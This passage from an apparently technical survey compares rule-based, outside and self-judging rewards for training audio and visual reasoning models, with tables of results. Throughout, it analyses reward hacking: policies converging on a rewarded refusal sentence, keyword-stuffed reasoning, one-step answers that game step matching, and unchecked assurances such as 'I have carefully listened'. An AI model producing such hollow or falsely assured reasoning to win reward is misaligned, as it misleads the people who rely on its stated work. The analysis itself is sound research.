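The training algorithm also affected how often the policy hacked the reward. In an extreme test, one exact refusal sentence earned 5 points and most other responses lost 1. GRPO led to hacking in 48% to 53% of responses, depending on the policy's size. RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group, led to hacking in 67% to 68%. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization weakens extreme rewards, so the policy moves towards the refusal more slowly. But normalization can also magnify a tiny preference, as it does with the stock phrase, so this result may not hold for a judge whose scores differ only slightly.

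### DeepSeek's case against process rewards

The strongest general objection to process reward models comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on training text models to reason. DeepSeek used rules to check answers and formatting, and the report gives three reasons for not using process reward models. First, it is difficult to divide general reasoning into small steps. Second, it is difficult to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are hard to collect at scale. Third, the report argues that a process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training process.

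The report says that these reward models rank finished answers well, but that their benefit in training was too limited to justify the extra computation. It doesn't publish the experiments behind this judgment, and it says that the failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work.

Later multimodal work has mostly avoided the problem of defining a step for reasoning in general. URSA's training data consist of mathematics solutions already written as numbered steps, and judges that use an overall score or a checklist don't need steps. The collapse to one long step in PURE shows that the problem gets worse when the policy can choose where its steps begin and end.

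VisualPRM and URSA both learned from automatic labels and chose answers better than a majority vote in their own tests, so labels don't have to be accurate to be useful for ranking. This only partly answers the objection about labels, because DeepSeek had already conceded the point about ranking. When URSA's judge was used for training, simple rewards failed even though the judge ranked answers well.

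PS-GRPO is the best evidence that reward hacking isn't inevitable, since it used a fixed judge and still beat plain GRPO. SophiaVL-R1 also beat plain GRPO, using Trust-GRPO and a fading reward to limit the judge's influence. Both methods succeeded by giving the judge less control over the reward, which suggests DeepSeek was right that using a judge's scores directly is dangerous.

Neither result rules out hacking in longer training. URSA's settings imply about 60 to 480 updates, depending on whether its batch size of 512 refers to questions or responses, while DeepSeek describes thousands of training steps. A policy trained for longer might learn to avoid sudden drops without reasoning any better.

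The objection about computation also stands. Generating and labeling solutions for URSA's judge took about 770 GPU-hours and training the judge took another 380, compared with about 580 for PS-GRPO. The judge therefore needed about twice as much GPU time as the training it supported, not counting the computation Gemini used to write altered solutions. Developers can spread this computation over several policies by reusing a fixed judge, but retraining it whenever a policy learns to exploit it would add the computation that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

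## Fixed rules and self-judging as alternatives to an outside judge

Training against an outside judge makes most sense if the judge can find mistakes that the policy can't. A separate model may be stronger than the policy or have different weaknesses, and it applies the same standard throughout training. But developers have to choose and run a second model, its blind spots become part of the reward, and its standard doesn't rise as the policy improves. Some methods therefore compute the reward from fixed rules instead, and others have the policy judge its own reasoning.

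### How independent an outside judge is

A separate model can still make the same mistakes as the policy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), language models graded each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated models more accurate than itself. A judge could therefore overrate a policy early in training and underrate it once the policy becomes more accurate than the judge.

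Choosing a judge from a different family of models should reduce the overlap. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues paired a Gemini model with a Qwen model to label AudioProcessBench.

A fixed standard can stay valid as the policy improves. For example, the splash in the well comes after eight seconds however good the policy becomes, so a criterion that requires that figure never needs updating. A fixed standard becomes a problem when the judge can no longer distinguish the policy's better reasoning chains from its worse ones.

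A judge that changes along with the policy may score the same reasoning chain well at one training step and badly at the next. In *What Is Missing*, Stranges and Yang (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter text model learn from its own critiques. The training loss fell by 0.0059 when a frozen copy wrote the critiques and by 0.0033 when the model being trained wrote them. This is weak evidence for a fixed judge, since the loss measures how well the model learned the judge's preferences, not whether its answers improved.

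### Counting words

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs*, introduced CESAR, which uses a program to compute every part of the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with

R = 5a + f + C + K + L

where a is 1 for a right answer and f is 1 for correct formatting. The other three terms concern the reasoning chain:

C = overlap(chain, answer) + overlap(chain, question and options)

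K = structure phrases + logic phrases + audio terms

L = 1 − n/256

The overlap of two texts is the number of concepts they share, divided by the number of concepts in whichever text has more. In practice, the program can count shared words instead. K counts expressions from fixed lists, such as "first", "rather than", "therefore", "suggests" and "pitch". L penalizes long chains, and n is the length of the chain.

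The researchers also mention scaling each reward to between 0 and 1. If every reward is in that range, a right answer scores at least 5 and a wrong one at most 4, so well-worded reasoning can't make up for a wrong answer.

The consistency reward, C, is a poor test of consistency. One of the paper's examples asks how many times a telephone rings. A model trained only on outcomes wrote that it "rings three times" and answered "2". Unless the program treats "three" and "3" as the same concept, the overlap between chain and answer is zero for both "2" and the correct answer, "3". The score also depends heavily on length. If a chain has 40 different words and includes both words of a two-word answer, the overlap is 2/40, or 0.05. If it had 20 different words, including the same two, the overlap would be 0.1.

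K is even easier to satisfy. For the well question, a model could write, "Given the sound in the audio, the evidence suggests 200–300 m, since it is the best fit." This contains six listed expressions and no physics. The program can detect rambling and missing vocabulary, but not a false delay or a wrong formula. Changing "8 seconds" to "2.5 seconds" in a chain would barely change its reward.

Even so, accuracy on MMAU test-mini rose with each addition. The last column shows how the same models did when they answered without reasoning.

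| Training | With reasoning (%) | Direct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, answer and format | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| + consistency | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| + keywords | 76.2 | 74.8 |
| + reworded training questions | 76.5 | 75.0 |
| + length penalty | 77.1 | 73.7 |

No addition after plain GRPO raised the score by more than one point, and the standard error is about 1.4 points. The researchers also tried different limits on reasoning length and reported each version's score at the limit that worked best on these same questions, which inflates the scores somewhat.

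The full CESAR method gained 3.4 points from reasoning, while plain GRPO gained 0.1, but part of that difference came from CESAR's direct answers getting slightly worse. The improvement with reasoning could come from the listed phrases prompting a model to compare options and cite evidence, from shorter reasoning chains, or from the extra training signal when all the answers in a group are right.

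Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o Audio compare CESAR's reasoning with that of the outcome-trained model. It rated CESAR's reasoning better in 63.85% of cases, with ties split equally. The judge also received the correct answer, so it may have given a higher rating to whichever reasoning reached that answer.

### Matching the results of steps

Rules can check more when they have a reference solution. In *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a method for questions about images, the policy must end every step with a clearly marked result, such as a number, an expression or a short phrase. A program compares these results with those in the reference solution, allowing small numerical differences and treating equivalent expressions as equal. Matches must come in the same order as in the reference, and each reference result counts only once.

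If m is the share of the policy's steps whose results match, the reward is

R = 0.10f + 0.25a + 0.75 × a × m × (1 + 0.15c)

where c is 1 if the last step's result equals the final answer. Because a multiplies the whole process term, matching steps earn nothing when the answer is wrong.

The table applies this formula to the well question, assuming the reference contains four results: a delay of 8 s, a fall time of 7.24 s, a depth of 257 m and the range 200–300 m. All responses have correct formatting.

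| Response | Results matched | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 4 of 4 | 1.21 |
| Lucky guess: 2.5 s, echo formula, 200–300 m | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| Checks the ends of the range: 7.0 s, 8.7 s, 200–300 m | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| One step giving only 200–300 m | 1 of 1 | 1.21 |
| Return trip forgotten, wrong range | doesn't count | 0.10 |

The program catches the false delay, which CESAR's rules would miss, and gives the derivation almost twice the reward of the lucky guess. But an equally valid solution earns no more than the guess if its intermediate numbers are different. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and make clear that the program doesn't judge the prose around the results, so a step can misdescribe the image and still earn credit for the right number.

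The fourth row points to another weakness. The formula divides by the number of steps the policy wrote, not the number in the reference. This prevents padding, as intended, but a policy can get the full reward by writing a single step that contains only the answer, even if it guessed. The paper doesn't report whether responses became shorter. Training used only 1,000 groups of eight responses and penalized drifting from the starting model, either of which might have prevented shortening.

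The references come from VisualPRM400K and include only steps labeled correct, but they may still contain a bad step if a model could guess the right answer despite it. StructReward needs no judge during training, but it relies on judgments that models made when they produced the dataset.

Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 50.8% to 54.4% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, from 60.3% to 64.4% for the 4-billion and from 66.2% to 70.6% for the 8-billion. But the method includes much more than the step reward. The policy first imitated 5,000 worked solutions, and it also learned to judge its own earlier responses and to find errors that a stronger model had planted in them. Removing the planted errors lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's average to 63.0%, and removing the judging exercises lowered it to 63.5%. Li and colleagues didn't publish a version trained the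 same way but rewarded only for its answers, so the step reward's contribution is unknown.

### A policy that judges itself

AudioRSI, published in October 2026 by the team behind CESAR, has the policy judge its own reasoning. The policy, again Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, writes eight chains for each question. A copy of the policy then receives the recording, the question and two of the chains, and judges which chain has the better reasoning or whether they tie.

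A chain gets 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Its comparison score, s, is its average against the other seven chains, and the full reward is

R = a + f + s

with a and f again standing for a right answer and correct formatting. Training uses GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

The judge compares every pair twice, with the chains in opposite positions, which makes 8 × 7 = 56 comparisons per question. If it always favored the first chain it read, every chain would get the same score and the bias would cancel out. Self-judging removes the need for a separate model, but these comparisons still take computation. Fan and colleagues don't report how much longer training takes than with an answer reward alone.

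The judge stays frozen for 200 training steps. The current policy then replaces it if the policy's answers are at least as accurate as the judge's on the current batch of training questions. This condition is meant to keep a worsened policy from becoming the judge, but a batch has only eight questions, so luck can easily decide the result. The check also measures how well a model answers, which Zhao and colleagues found to be only a rough guide to how well it judges.

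### A difference of ten questions

The researchers compared several versions on the 1,000 questions of MMAU test-mini. The frozen outside judge was Ke-Omni-R, which also started from Qwen2.5-Omni-7B but was trained only on outcomes.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards only | 74.6 |
| Frozen outside judge | 75.1 |
| Self-judge, replaced every 50 steps | 74.6 |
| Self-judge, replaced every 100 steps | 75.6 |
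| Self-judge, replaced every 200 steps | 76.1 |
| Self-judge, replaced every 500 steps | 76.0 |
| Self-judge, replaced every 1,000 steps | 75.1 |

The self-judge leads the outside judge by ten questions. If the two models differed in correctness on 100 questions, the split would be 55 to 45, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs. They chose the 200-step interval using these same results, which slightly favors that interval.

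The self-judged policy stayed ahead at every checkpoint in the second half of training. The policy with the frozen judge nearly caught up around step 5,000 and then stopped improving. Successive checkpoints come from the same run, so they don't independently confirm the lead.

The comparison with the outside judge also changes both which model judges and whether it is ever replaced. Comparing the rows with different intervals tests replacement more directly, and the results fit the idea that a judge can change too often or too rarely. But those rows differ by at most 15 questions, and the researchers didn't test keeping the original policy as the judge throughout.

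Ke-Omni-R also lacks the main advantages of an outside judge, because it shares its origins with the policy and is no more accurate than a policy trained on outcomes. A stronger judge might do better. AudioRubrics, which used Gemini-3.1-Pro as its judge, reached 78.0% on this benchmark from the same starting model, though with different training questions.

There is somewhat better evidence that self-judging improves on an answer reward alone. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.0% on MMAR, from 54.5% to 55.9% on MMAU-Pro (a harder successor to MMAU), and from 62.08% to 62.52% on MMSU. The researchers hadn't used these benchmarks to choose the interval, but they also didn't test the frozen judge on them, so the gains don't show that replacing the judge helps.

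Fan and colleagues write that, on MMAU test-mini, AudioRSI beats every system trained on the same question set, AVQA, without an outside reward model. Their tables leave out CESAR, which also used AVQA and scored 77.1%. Even without the reworded questions and the length penalty, CESAR reached 76.2%, so counting words did about as well as having the policy judge its own reasoning. CESAR also leads on MMSU, with 64.24%, but trails on MMAR, with 62.7%.

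### Reasoning that sounds careful

To measure changes in the reasoning, the researchers searched 1,000 chains for phrases much like the ones CESAR rewards. Words such as "since" and "therefore" appeared in 94.4% of AudioRSI's chains and 62.7% of Ke-Omni-R's. Phrases that justify the chosen answer rose from 3.5% to 22.2%. AudioRSI doesn't reward these phrases directly, so its judge probably favored chains that contained them. The researchers note that these counts measure only wording and don't show whether the reasoning is correct.

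Some of the new wording adds assurance without evidence, such as the claim in some chains that the audio "clearly and unmistakably captures" something. When asked how often a word occurs in a recording, the trained model gave the right count and added, "I have carefully listened to the entire audio and confirmed this count." It also wrote that the word occurs nowhere else, which Fan and colleagues interpret as a sign of systematic analysis. But a model could write both statements after a wrong count. If the judge rewards such assurances, the policy can learn to write them without checking anything, which would be reward hacking.

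GPT-4o Audio, which played no part in training, preferred AudioRSI's reasoning to Ke-Omni-R's in 74.7% of comparisons and to the untrained model's in 81.2%. It scores only 62.5% on MMAU test-mini, below all three models it was comparing, so it may often have failed to tell which reasoning matched the recording. The researchers also note that it may favor explicit, structured wording, and they treat its judgments as supporting evidence rather than proof.

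### When the judge mishears too

The most serious objection to self-judging is that the judge is likely to interpret a recording the way the policy does. Suppose the judge compares the four responses to the well question. It ranks chains higher if their delay matches its own estimate from the recording, and it breaks ties by favoring better physics. The two chains that use the echo formula tie. The table shows the results if the judge correctly estimates the delay at eight seconds and if it estimates 2 to 2.5 seconds.

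| Response | Score, hears 8 s | Advantage | Score, hears 2–2.5 s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 1.00 | +1.00 | 0.33 | +0.33 |
| Lucky guess | 0.17 | +0.17 | 0.83 | +0.83 |
| Return trip forgotten | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Echo formula, 340 m | 0.17 | −0.83 | 0.83 | −0.17 |

If the judge correctly identifies the delay in the audio, it greatly reduces the reward for the lucky guess. If it gets the delay wrong, training reinforces the guess two and a half times as strongly as the derivation. The policy then becomes more likely to report the false delay, and this updated policy becomes the judge at the next replacement.

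This is different from the more familiar worry that models favor their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V3.2 favored its own responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored those of other models. In AudioRSI, the same policy writes all eight chains, so a general preference for or against its own writing would mostly cancel out, but a shared mishearing still favors some chains over others.

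Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an unreliable judge would pass on its errors at every replacement. They reply that the judge has the recording, so it can reject claims that a text-only judge would have to accept. In one of their examples, it rejected a chain that mentioned a train because the recording contained a jet engine. The reward for right answers also stays in place throughout training, which discourages mishearings that lead to wrong answers but not lucky guesses, since their answers are right.

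Three people who didn't know which models had written the chains checked the judge's verdicts in four cases and agreed with all of them. A judge choosing at random would match them on all four about one time in 16. In three of the cases, only the preferred chain had the right answer, so the judge could have picked it by answering the question itself. The two chains in each case also came from different models, whereas in training the judge compares chains from the policy alone. The cases therefore don't test whether the judge notices a mishearing that it shares. The researchers describe the audit as illustrative and make no claim about how often the judge agrees with people.

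Other results raise some concern about self-judging. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AudioRSI's starting model, was worse at judging its own chains than at judging other models' chains. On MMSU, AudioRSI scored higher than Ke-Omni-R on reasoning, 80.54% against 78.06%, but lower on perception, 45.62% against 47.09%. The perception gap is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that self-judging improved the model's audio perception.

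The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar problem with images. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its answers more consistent while it relies on language patterns and makes too little use of the image. According to the survey, the strongest multimodal systems increasingly use information from outside the model, such as search results or object detector output. For the well question, a simple program that finds sudden sounds in the waveform could measure the eight seconds between the voice and the splash. Either a self-judge or an outside judge could then check the delay against that measurement instead of relying on its own interpretation of the audio.
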